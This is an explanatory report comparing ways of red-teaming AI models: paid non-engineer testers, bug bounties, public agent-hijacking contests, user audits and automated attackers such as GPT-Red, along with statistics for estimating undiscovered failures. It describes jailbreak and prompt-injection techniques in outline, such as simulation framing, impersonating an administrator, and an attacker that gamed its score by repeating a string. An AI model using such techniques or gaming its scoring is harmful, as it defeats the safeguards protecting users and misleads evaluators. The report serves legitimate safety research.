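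Differences between the tests may explain why an open crowd succeeded where selected testers had failed. The questions were different, the feedback was faster, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have reacted to people who kept setting them off. Both technical and literary approaches had some success, including codes, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* credits the variety of techniques that participants used. HackerOne ran the challenge with Anthropic and sells access to such testers. Neither company has published the participants' professions.

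### Why bounties need newcomers

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied rewards from 35 public HackerOne bounties to find out how much one hunter can be expected to discover. Rewards rose as a hunter found more flaws in a programme, but the chance of finding another fell faster.

Bug bounty hunters did better by moving to another programme than by staying in one. Within a single programme, a hunter's chance of finding a k-th flaw was roughly proportional to k^−1.85, while the total reward for k flaws was proportional to k^1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it was proportional to k^−0.45, and by the tenth find it was about 35% of what it was for the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slightly, in proportion to k^0.19.

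Bug bounty hunters did move on to newer programmes. The number of bugs found in a typical programme peaked soon after launch, then fell to about 40% of the first week's level by the tenth week. For each new programme that opened in a month, existing programmes each received roughly one fewer report.

Maillart and colleagues explain the pattern with an older theory that each hunter's skills and habits reveal some flaws and not others. Once a hunter has found the flaws that suit her, the rest are much harder to find. The researchers therefore advise companies to focus on recruiting new people, even if that means doing less to keep those who have done well. In their data, programmes with twice as many hunters had about 2.14 times as many finds. Some of that could be because well-known companies attract more hunters and also have more software to search.

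This is some of the best evidence that outsiders search differently, and it comes from real, paid work. It has two weaknesses as an argument for hiring writers. First, the researchers could not see how many hours anyone worked, so a hunter's finds may have declined because she left for a better-paid programme before running out of ideas. Second, these newcomers already knew computer security and were new only to a programme. Maillart and colleagues think finding software flaws generally takes a high level of programming skill.

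The advice to keep recruiting probably does carry over. An open trial can identify good testers, but a company that keeps the same ten for years may get less and less from them, at least until it releases a new model. Prizes for universal jailbreaks have also been rising, which is consistent with each new one being harder to find. Anthropic's maximum went from $15,000 to $25,000 and then $35,000. But companies may instead be raising prizes because they are more worried about the risk as their models become more capable.

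### Paying for finds or for hours

In its first trial, Anthropic paid about $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, while July AI's adverts offered writers at least $30. The pay was also very unequal. Testers submitted only 113 reports, so at least 70 of the 183 active testers submitted none and can't have won a bounty. In the public demonstration, everyone except the four winning entrants worked for nothing.

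A tester who worked 26 hours at $30 an hour would earn $780. She would need a 5.2% chance of winning to expect the same from a bounty that paid only its top prize of $15,000. An experienced jailbreaker might reasonably believe her chances were that good, but a novelist who had never tried jailbreaking would be unwise to assume so. Paying per find therefore tends to attract people who are already confident or who would do it for fun.

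Payment also affects what bounty hunters look for. A hunter has good reason to concentrate on flaws that are clearly in scope and easy to prove, and to ignore a subtle bias that staff might dispute. If only the first report earns money, she may keep a promising idea to herself. She also has little reason to record failed attempts, and she can stop once she has met the standard for payment. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers might have found more powerful attacks if payment had required more than half the detail.

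A tester paid by the hour can spend a day on a question and find nothing. This makes hourly pay better for checking that a model behaves well across many ordinary situations, where the most useful result may be that nothing went wrong. But it gives testers no financial reason to try anything difficult. Paying for each conversation, as Anthropic did with its crowdworkers, rewards people for finishing quickly.

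A company could combine the two by paying writers for their time and adding a bonus for a failure type that nobody had reported. It would then have to decide which reports share a cause, so the bonus should probably be small enough that a wrong decision doesn't matter much.

### Widening the bounty

In 2021, Twitter paid people to find harms instead of security flaws. It published the code that automatically cropped pictures on its site and offered small cash prizes at DEF CON to people who showed that it treated some groups unfairly. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the software tended to favour those that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Another prizewinning entry showed that it favoured English text over Arabic.

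Twitter's bounty for finding harms in its image-cropping software avoided some of the problems with testing chatbots. The software gave the same result each time for the same picture, and anyone could run it without Twitter's permission. Twitter judged entries on the harm they revealed, so knowing a language or a community could help an entrant win money. But the event lasted only about a week, and entrants still had to be able to run the code.

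*Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), a report by the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, drew lessons from security bounties and argued that programmes for social harms would need a wider scope and the participation of the people affected. Involving them would bring in testers who know what a harm looks like, but it would make severity even harder to rate, because a company would be deciding how much each group's complaint was worth.

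*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes an approach that depends less on prizes: a standard form for reporting AI flaws, companies that accept reports on a much wider range of problems, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer whose models might have the same flaw. A standard form could especially help lay testers by prompting them to record details, such as the model version, that they might not know staff need. The form would not solve the problem of duplicates, though sorting similar reports matters less when no prize depends on it.

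The proposal also calls for a safe harbour, so that testers don't lose access to a model for testing it, as one laboratory lost access to OpenAI's. Invitation-only bounties protect the people they admit, but they let a company choose who may examine it. A safe harbour would protect anyone who follows published rules, including critics the company would not have invited. People with bad intentions may claim to be testing, but the rules can limit this by requiring testers to promptly report what they find and not to use or spread it.

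Existing protection for testers is inconsistent. Google's policy on prohibited uses makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, which could cover a novelist as well as a researcher. HackerOne's record of a disclosure programme that Anthropic has since closed shows that a standard safe harbour applied, but the entry for an AI safe harbour is blank. Testers may still have been protected, but a hobbyist reading the record could not be sure that a promise made to security researchers also covered jailbreaking a chatbot.

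## How does it compare with public contests, user audits and automated attackers?

Bug bounties exclude most of the failures lay people notice, but companies have other ways of learning from outsiders. In a public contest, people compete to make models fail in scenarios the organisers have written. A user audit begins when people tell each other about something odd in a product they already use. Automated attackers need hardly any people. Paying writers and gamers to test a model makes most sense if they would find something these methods miss.

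### Games that needed no training

In 2023 several games turned attacking a chatbot into a puzzle. In Gandalf, made by the security company Lakera, players try to coax a password out of a chatbot whose defences get stronger at each level. In Tensor Trust, players write instructions to protect an imaginary bank account, then try to talk their way into other players' accounts. HackAPrompt was a prize contest in which entrants worked through increasingly difficult levels, mostly by getting a model to print a set phrase.

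Anyone who could type could play. Players found out within seconds whether a message had worked, so they could learn by trial and error. Since the secrets were imaginary, they didn't have to read or write anything unpleasant. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites all three games among the cases where skilled people did better than attack software.

The simple rules that made these games easy to play also limited what players could find. Players win Gandalf by getting its chatbot to reveal a password, so nobody playing it will discover that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to speakers of one dialect.

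### Contests for attacking agents

Later contests replaced the imaginary passwords with more realistic work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security start-up Gray Swan ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies sponsored it. Contestants tried to make AI agents break their own rules in 44 scenarios, using simulated tools. In one scenario, a shopping assistant should have refused to buy a gun because its instructions listed the customer's age as 14.

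Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) worked. Every model failed in every type of scenario. The paper reports a higher success rate, 12.7%, because it counts successful sessions rather than single attempts, and a contestant could try many times in a session. Contestants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they used prompt injection and 5.7% when they wrote to the agent directly.

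The prizes came to $171,800, or about $2.77 per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the models and judging the results. But many successes were near copies of each other. One template, with a gap for the harmful request, worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on one of Google's models. Some prizes went to the people with the most successes, so anyone with a good template had a reason to keep using it.

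Gray Swan ran a follow-up in late 2025 with 13 newer models and $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

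The overall success rate was 3.2%, almost the same as in the spring. The task was harder and the entrants were different, so the similar rates don't rule out an improvement in model safety. The organisers gave attackers more information than a real criminal would usually have, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger.

A few people had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. Four of the five groups were each written by a single person. The attacks in the largest group presented the situation as a simulation, and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. That idea requires no programming and could easily have come from science fiction, but the paper doesn't give its inventor's profession.

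Few attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the best-defended model, but those that did often worked on other models too. The organisers collected 44 of these attacks and tried them on every other model, and between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that only counts successes would therefore undervalue someone who found one difficult attack compared with someone who found a hundred easy ones.

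Contestants' successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to their attempts, whereas bug bounty hunters found it increasingly hard to find another bug in the same programme. But contestants may not have kept finding new types of failure, because someone can reuse a good template for weeks, and successes on two of the models rose sharply when widely applicable templates appeared.

### Who are the 15,000?

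In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena, its contest website, with its largest prize fund so far. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the new contest offers $300,000 for prompt injection attacks on agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until November 2.

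Press coverage puts the Arena's community at about 15,000 people. A translated profile of the company, Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, calls them security experts. According to Kahn, though, the number comes from participation in the Arena's Discord chat channel, which is open to people who are merely curious. Far fewer people entered either of the 2025 contests.

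Nobody has published a breakdown of the community by profession, so the best evidence is about individuals. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Forbes profiles Cameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, who started jailbreaking models for fun. In almost a year he entered more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, less than $10 per challenge.

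Two people can't represent thousands, but the lawyer's success is stronger evidence than any job advert because it shows that someone from outside technology can beat a large field that includes professionals.

It may be getting harder for people like the lawyer to take part. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in 2024 people could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Attacks on agents take much more technical skill to set up, and he says fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. But he says an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could still become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

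Fredrikson's admission that the pool has shrunk is more convincing than his claim that newcomers can succeed, because his company depends on attracting entrants. Gray Swan has responded with challenges for beginners, training certificates and a way for the best performers to join its paid testing work. This is close to the open trial that seemed the safest way to recruit, but it can't show whether beginners who give up over the technical set-up could have written good attacks.

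### Failures that people meet in ordinary use

Nobody recruits the testers in a user audit. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines how ordinary users notice a product behaving badly, tell other people and test their suspicions together. One well-known case involved the picture-cropping software that was later the subject of Twitter's bounty.

In September 2020, a white Twitter user posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague and noticed that the preview showed only his own face. Other users then posted pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and swapped the faces or changed details such as the colour of a tie to see whether something other than skin colour explained the result. This was a reasonable experiment that required no coding. Twitter ran its own tests, found some bias, and in 2021 largely stopped cropping pictures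 automatically.

Users chose the question themselves, which contestants on the Arena can't do. The failure they found also affected people who weren't trying to break anything. The drawback is that the company learned about the failure in public, after release.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when ChatGPT users noticed within days that an update had made it flatter them and agree with poor ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update in response, although it had released it despite similar concerns from some of its own testers. The company later said that those testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because its other tests looked good.

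Flattery is easy to notice because everyone gets it, but many other chatbot failures are harder for users to find together. Twitter's software cropped a picture the same way for everyone, while two people who ask a chatbot the same question usually get different replies, in private. Someone who gets worse advice because of her dialect sees only her own conversation, so she can't compare it with anyone else's. Users can also miss a bias when the evidence is in front of them, as most participants did in Penn State's experiments with an emotion-recognition system.

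*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool called IndieLabel. A person rates a small number of online comments, and the tool predicts how she would rate many more and shows her where a commercial filter for toxic comments would rate them differently. In a trial, people without technical training found known problems and some that had received little attention, such as the filter flagging insults once aimed at groups that now use them about themselves.

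Such tools make a user audit more like recruited testing, because somebody has to find the participants and choose the system. Participants still judge the system by their own standards, which is the main strength of a user audit. A company could learn a lot by watching what users complain about, then hiring people from the affected group to look for related failures.

### Software that tries hundreds of times

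Automated red teaming ranges from a short script that resends a message with small changes to an agent that plans a series of attacks. Its most obvious advantage is that it can repeat tedious work that would bore a human tester.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares automated and manual attacks on Crucible, a free website of AI security puzzles. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. People who used some automation on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who did everything by hand. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs Crucible.

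The gap doesn't show that automation causes success. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones, and 41.1% of all users never solved anything. Someone who typed two messages and left would count as a failure for manual testing, whereas a person who wrote a script had already decided to persist. People are also more likely to automate a challenge they find hard, which biases the comparison against automation. More than half of the cases that Mulla and colleagues count as automated also included manual sessions.

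When people did succeed by hand, they were usually quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. This is partly because people rarely write a script for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. One person got a secret on the twelfth message by disguising the request as a riddle. On a different challenge, a script kept varying a database query and succeeded on its 614th attempt, with the help of a misspelt word. A writer might well have thought of the riddle, but hardly anyone would have had the patience to make 614 attempts by hand.

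Dreadnode has since automated more of the process. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack and 450 ways of altering a message, runs the attacks and grades the results. In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout model, one operator ran 674 attacks in about three hours without writing any code, and about 85% of them succeeded.

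Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* lists several limits. Llama Scout is a mid-sized open model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best-defended models of 2026. A full assessment takes days. The model that runs the agent sometimes refuses to attack because it treats the operator's goal as harmful, so the team used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5, which both wrote and judged the attacks. Nobody has formally compared the agent with expert humans. Dheekonda thinks skilled people are still better at social engineering that depends on context, at long chains of reasoning, and at attacking kinds of systems that have rarely been attacked.

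A tool like this could help a writer more than an engineer, since the engineer could already write the scripts. A novelist with an idea for an attack could ask the agent to try 200 versions of it. She would still need help with the results, because many of the findings listed as critical may be the automatic judge's mistakes. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise argues that automation should complement people's judgement instead of replacing it.

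### People against algorithms

Nasr and colleagues came much closer to a fair comparison. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to let almost no attacks through. They adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

Their search software kept a pool of attacks, used a language model to rewrite some of them, tested the new versions on the target and used the results to decide what to rewrite next. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same systems. The top prize was $8,000, and anyone who found the shortest successful attack on a challenge could win another $200, which gave contestants a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

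People and search software attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The software succeeded on 69% of them, using up to 800 queries on each, while at least one person succeeded on each of the 29.

The comparison favors the crowd, because its perfect score combines the efforts of up to several hundred people, while the software had only one run at each scenario. If every run had an independent 31% chance of failing, four runs would leave only about 0.9% of scenarios unsolved (0.31⁴). Failures probably cluster on the hardest scenarios, so extra runs would help less than this calculation suggests, but Nasr and colleagues also expect them to help a lot.

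The result is closer when the software is compared with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the software, and the other two did worse than the software. So in 2025 an exceptional person could still beat a good algorithm, but a company hiring at random probably wouldn't get one.

Automated attackers, like paid testers, can also exploit the scoring without revealing much about the defence. In one experiment, an automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. Nasr and colleagues recommend examining what the attacks do as well as their scores, which is good advice for human testing too.

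### A trained attacker pulls ahead

The most important comparison on a recent model comes from *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. During training, the attacker earned a reward when it made a defending model fail, and the defender earned one when it resisted the attack and still finished its original task. As the defender improved, the attacker had to find new attacks that worked.

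At first the researchers trained the attacker against a single defender, and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Its attacks became more varied when they trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. This resembles the argument for mixed teams, except that here the variety came from the targets.

OpenAI then gave GPT-Red the scenarios from Gray Swan's contest of late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI says GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of them, compared with 13% for humans. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without this training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it first.

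The 13% figure almost certainly understates what the contestants achieved together. Claude Opus 4.5 was the model they broke in the fewest scenarios, 13 out of 37 (35%). They must have done at least as well on GPT-5.1 in the scenarios it faced, so OpenAI's figure is probably an average for individual human attacks. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, counted a scenario as a human success if anyone broke it. GPT-Red may well beat the whole crowd too, but the published figures don't establish that.

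GPT-Red could also practise on the target and sometimes see a record of what it had done, and OpenAI ran the test itself. Even so, the gap is large, and it appeared in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red can also deceive a target the way a writer or con artist might. After practising in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and persuaded an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to 50 cents.

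### Repeating an attack and inventing one

Success rates don't distinguish between a new type of attack and another version of an old one. OpenAI noted in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Dreadnode's agent mostly works from a catalogue, so its 674 attacks are useful for testing whether a model resists known methods but much less likely to reveal a new one.

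One of GPT-Red's best attacks imitates the target model's own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues describe it as novel when GPT-Red discovered it, though other researchers found it at around the same time. But human contestants were already using attacks of this general kind in the spring of 2025, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, and this was the most successful strategy in the contest that autumn and winter. GPT-Red may have reached the idea independently and developed it further, but people had already found this kind of attack.

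Automated attackers also learn from people more directly. According to Forbes, Gray Swan uses attacks from the Arena to train Shade, its automated attacker. If Shade later beats the contestants, the lawyer and the others whose attacks it was trained on should get some of the credit. A company that stopped recruiting people because of such a result might have nothing new to train its software on a year or two later.

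GPT-Red worked in scenarios that somebody had already written, towards a goal somebody had already chosen. Finding a new situation in which an agent causes harm is a different task, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not cover.

*X-AgentRed* (2026) presents software that also attempts this task, searching for harmful combinations of the services an agent can use. Across four frontier agents, it found 192 harmful scenarios, compared with 105 and 27 for two earlier automated methods, and it tried a wider range of tools than either. The researchers did not compare it with people, so it isn't clear how many of these scenarios a thoughtful human tester would have found, or which others.

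People also still shape what automated attackers find by writing their instructions, as Feffer and colleagues showed. For example, someone had to think of caste discrimination before anyone could tell software to look for it.

### Does the advantage last?

If writers and gamers are worth recruiting because they have a skill that models respond to, their advantage should last as models improve. They now have to outperform better automated attackers as well as get past better defences.

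People seem to be losing their advantage over software when the target and goal are fixed. In 2025, the best individual did slightly better than a single run of a search algorithm, but by July 2026 people were a long way behind GPT-Red. These were different tests, so the results don't establish a trend. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for some of its largest training runs of this kind, which few other organisations could afford. But the cost of a given level of AI performance tends to fall, and a company that wants thousands of variations on a known attack already has little reason to pay writers for them.

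It is harder to tell whether people can still break the newest models. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts in the contest scenarios. When Wallace and colleagues ran the stored human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, none of them really worked. But people had written those attacks for older models, and contestants who could study GPT-5.6 might do better with new ones.

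None of these studies separates writers from engineers, so they can't show whether non-engineers are falling behind faster than engineers. Fredrikson's account suggests they might be, at least in contests, because attacking an agent now takes more technical preparation. Tools that accept plain language could reverse that. A company could also do the preparation itself and give its writers a simple page with a box for the hidden message, as Gray Swan did in 2025.

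There is now a stronger case for recruiting non-engineers to decide what to test than to carry out the attacks. Software can already keep varying an attack for longer than any person, but it is less qualified to judge whether a remark is insulting or whether a parent in Oklahoma would worry about a particular history lesson. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, since nobody has run a contest in which people and software both choose their own questions.

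The methods differ most in who chooses the question and who pays when the answer turns out to be yes.

| Method | Who takes part | How open the task is | Payment | Cost to the organiser | Typical finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired non-engineers | People the company selects, such as writers | The company sets a topic or lets them explore | Usually by the hour, $30 to $70 in July AI's adverts | Wages, and staff to grade the results | Failures that depend on language, story or local knowledge |
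| Bug bounty | Mostly experienced hunters, sometimes by invitation | Narrow, with published rules | For each accepted report | Rewards, and staff to check reports | Hijacked agents and, in some programmes, universal jailbreaks |
| Public contest | Anyone who signs up, though a few skilled people dominate | Fixed scenarios and goals | Prizes | $40,000 to $300,000 in prizes for recent agent contests, plus computing and judging | Many working attacks, often variations on a few templates |
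| User audit | Ordinary users | Completely open | None | Little in advance, but the failure has already reached the public | Bias, flattery and other failures that users can see |
| Automated attacker | Software, with someone to set its goals | As open as the goals it receives | None, apart from the operator's salary | Computing, from a few hours to a very large training run | Large numbers of variations, mostly on known kinds of attack |

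## How can the reports of many different testers be turned into a measurement?

Suppose ten writers and ten engineers spend a month attacking a company's chatbot and hand in 500 failure reports. The company wants to know how often the chatbot fails and how many types of failure nobody has found yet. It can't get either number directly from the reports, because the testers chose what to try, some worked much longer than others, and the people who graded the results disagreed.

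### Why a count of successes is not a failure rate

A team's success rate depends heavily on what it attempts. Suppose that 40% of attempts to get an insult from a model work, but only 2% of attempts to get advice on weapons from it do. A team that spends 90% of its attempts on insults and the rest on weapons will report a success rate of about 36%, while a team with the opposite split will report about 6%.

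What testers report also depends on how many times they try an attack. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 tries (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). One tester could honestly report that it usually fails, while a more patient one could report that it succeeded.

Judges' mistakes distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. If 2% of replies are harmful, and a judge catches all of them but also flags 3% of the harmless ones, the measured rate will be 4.9%, and about 60% of the flagged replies will be harmless.

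Chouldechova and colleagues say that careless use of success rates is like comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another in a drug trial. They argue that researchers should first specify what counts as success, how often each harmful goal comes up, and the conditions of the attack, such as the model's settings and what the attacker knows. Testers with open-ended instructions decide for themselves how often each goal comes up, so their success rate partly reflects their own interests. That freedom helps them find new failures but makes their results a poor measure of how often the model fails.

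### The chance that the next report is new

A company can still use repeated reports to judge how much its testers have left to find. If nearly every report describes a type that several people have already found, those testers are probably running out of new types. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next report will describe a new type, calculated as the number of types reported exactly once divided by the total number of reports.

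If 50 of the company's 500 reports are of types seen only once, the next report has about a 10% chance of describing a new type (50 ÷ 500). This is because any of the 500 reports could have arrived last, and it would then have described a new type only if no other report described the same one, which is true of 50 of them.

The estimate gives the chance that the next report will be of a new type. A 10% chance doesn't mean that testers have found 90% of the types, because the unseen types could be ten that each account for 1% of reports or a thousand that each account for 0.01%.

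*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method from ecology to software testing. It studied fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it misbehave. Böhme compared each input to an animal caught in a forest, and each behaviour it triggers to a species. An ecologist who has caught many species only once can expect that many others remain uncaught, and Böhme proposed that the rare behaviours a fuzzer has found give similar information about those it has missed.

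He tested the idea by running a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing continued, even though the fuzzer adapted its inputs to what had worked, which the simplest version of the theory doesn't allow. This is encouraging because human testers also build on what has worked.

Böhme claims only to estimate what remains within the fuzzer's search space. Human testers have a search space too, so ten engineers who have nearly exhausted their ideas could bring the estimate down to 1% without trying what a writer would try first.

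Human reports cause other problems that a fuzzer's inputs don't. If one tester submits another 500 copies of a known attack, the estimate halves to 5% although nobody has learned anything. If the company instead discards duplicates, as a bug bounty might, every remaining type appears once and the estimate rises to 100%. To use the method, a company has to keep duplicates that testers found independently and remove those they copied.

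The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts the reports. If it sorts all 500 into ten broad topics, such as violence and privacy, probably no topic will have exactly one report, and the estimate will be zero. If it treats every change of wording as a new type, the estimate will be close to 100%. Somebody has to decide what counts as a common cause before anyone calculates the estimate, ideally without knowing which result the company would prefer.

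### When to stop testing

Companies usually check their results as they go. A developer who calculates the estimate every evening and stops at the first good one will sometimes stop because of a lucky result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a related method that gives an upper limit on the chance of a new failure type. The limit holds with a chosen level of confidence however often the developer checks.

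One test of the method used records of about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. A language model had identified the failures, and software sorted them into 538 types. With accurate labels, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new type. A second version used a cheaper, less reliable labeller and checked only some of its labels against accurate ones. It needed only 896 accurate labels, but 8,943 sessions. With either version, a few dozen testers working for an afternoon are unlikely to produce enough sessions to justify a claim that new types of failure have become rare.

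The method's guarantee applies to ordinary use only if the test sessions resemble ordinary use or differ from it in a known way. If testers attempted coding tasks twice as often as customers do, for example, the developer could give each coding failure half the weight. But nobody knows how much more often a novelist trying to make the system fail will type a particular request than a customer will. For most red teaming, the estimate therefore applies to the next report from similar testers rather than the next conversation with a customer.

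Li and colleagues also point out that their method does not account for how serious a failure is. A 1% chance of a new type of failure may be acceptable if the failure is a clumsy joke, but not if it is an agent deleting a hospital's records.

### Estimating how many types remain

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of types by comparing two groups. Ecologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking and releasing them, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have applied the method to code inspections, and *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites a review of the first ten years of that research.

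Suppose the engineers find 60 failure types and the writers find 40, including 20 that the engineers also found. The engineers have found half of the writers' types. If the writers' types are a fair sample of all types, the engineers have probably found about half of all types, so the total is about 120 (60 × 40 ÷ 20). Together, the two groups have found 80 types (60 + 40 − 20), which leaves about 40 to find.

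Now suppose the groups share only five types. Together they know of 95 types, more than before, but the formula gives a total of 480, so the company seems to be much further from finishing.

| Types both groups found | Types known | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 65 | 69 | 95% |
| 20 | 80 | 120 | 67% |
| 5 | 95 | 480 | 20% |

The estimate of 480 could be badly wrong. Suppose the model has 120 failure types, 60 technical and 60 that depend on language or story. The engineers find all 60 technical types and nothing else. The writers find 35 of the other types and five of the technical ones. The two groups have five types in common and together have missed only 25, but the formula gives an estimate of 385 missed types.

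The capture–recapture formula fails because it assumes that writers are equally likely to find a type whether or not the engineers found it. The case for mixed teams depends on writers and engineers searching in different places. If they do, they will find few of the same types, and the formula will overestimate how many remain to be found.

The opposite error, underestimating the total, is more dangerous. If both groups learned their attacks from the same forum, or mostly found the easy failures, they will report many of the same types even when many others remain unfound. With 35 shared types, the formula gives a total of 69 and a reassuring coverage of 95%, although there might be hundreds of types that neither group would think to look for.

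A company can partly check for the first problem by dividing its engineers into two teams. If each team finds 55 types and 50 are the same, the formula gives a total of 60.5, which suggests that the engineers have found nearly everything engineers can find. If there were 480 types, all equally easy to find, two teams that together found 60 would each find about 31 and share only about two. The company could do the same with its writers and treat the two totals as separate estimates of how many types each group can find. The estimates would still leave out failures that neither group can find.

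### Telling testers where to look

Assigning topics to testers, instead of letting them choose, is one way to make their reports easier to compare. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *STAR* (2024). Their 225 testers had 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models in January 2024.

Software wrote a separate set of instructions for each conversation by filling in a template at random. The instructions specified which rule the tester should try to make the model break, how aggressive to be, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. Testers chose their own topic within these limits. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Conversations averaged about 16 turns, and Google paid testers for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

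The random assignments spread the attacks fairly evenly across the groups, except for a few, such as Asian men, for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. This let them find a pattern they might have missed if testers had chosen their own attacks. The model wasn't significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender. But the results were worse for some combinations of the two, and the model was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

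The evidence that STAR improved coverage is weaker. Weidinger and colleagues plotted its conversations on a map of topics beside samples from Anthropic's crowdworkers and the 2023 DEF CON event, and judged by eye that coverage was similar. STAR's conversations were mostly about race, gender and medicine, as its instructions required. Testers in the other two exercises had more freedom, but their conversations also clustered, Anthropic's around malicious requests and DEF CON's around personal data, passwords and the model's training. Giving testers freedom doesn't seem to guarantee variety, but assigning topics produces variety only within those topics.

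The same map included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of these fell into a group of requests for advice and recommendations, compared with 1.3% of STAR's conversations and an even smaller share of those from the other two exercises. Some of the gap may reflect differences in writing style or in the models. Still, the gap is a strong reason not to treat a red team's success rate as the rate at which customers will encounter failures.

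### Who should judge, and what to do when judges disagree

STAR also matched judges to the subject. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, fact-checkers judged those on public affairs, and members of the targeted group usually judged hate speech and stereotypes. The researchers also had some people from outside the group judge, to see whether membership made a difference.

Members of the targeted group judged that the model broke the rule in 45% of cases. The paper gives two figures for outsiders, 30% in the text and 39% in a table. The second is more plausible, because the table also gives outsiders' rates for each of the two rules, and both are 41%. The difference between members and outsiders was clear for hate speech (50% compared with 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% compared with 41%). Members were more likely to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes,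 and outsiders gave the model more credit for a refusal or a disclaimer.

Group members carried out half of the attacks aimed at their group and outsiders carried out the other half. The two succeeded about equally often, with no significant difference. This fits the argument that some harms are visible only to people who know the community, but it suggests that such people may be more valuable as judges than as attackers. However, the instructions told everyone which group to target, so the experiment couldn't show whether members would have thought of better targets themselves. It also matched people by race and gender, which are much broader categories than membership of an online subculture.

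Two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third judge read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings. They found that the third judge usually weighed the arguments instead of simply taking a side.

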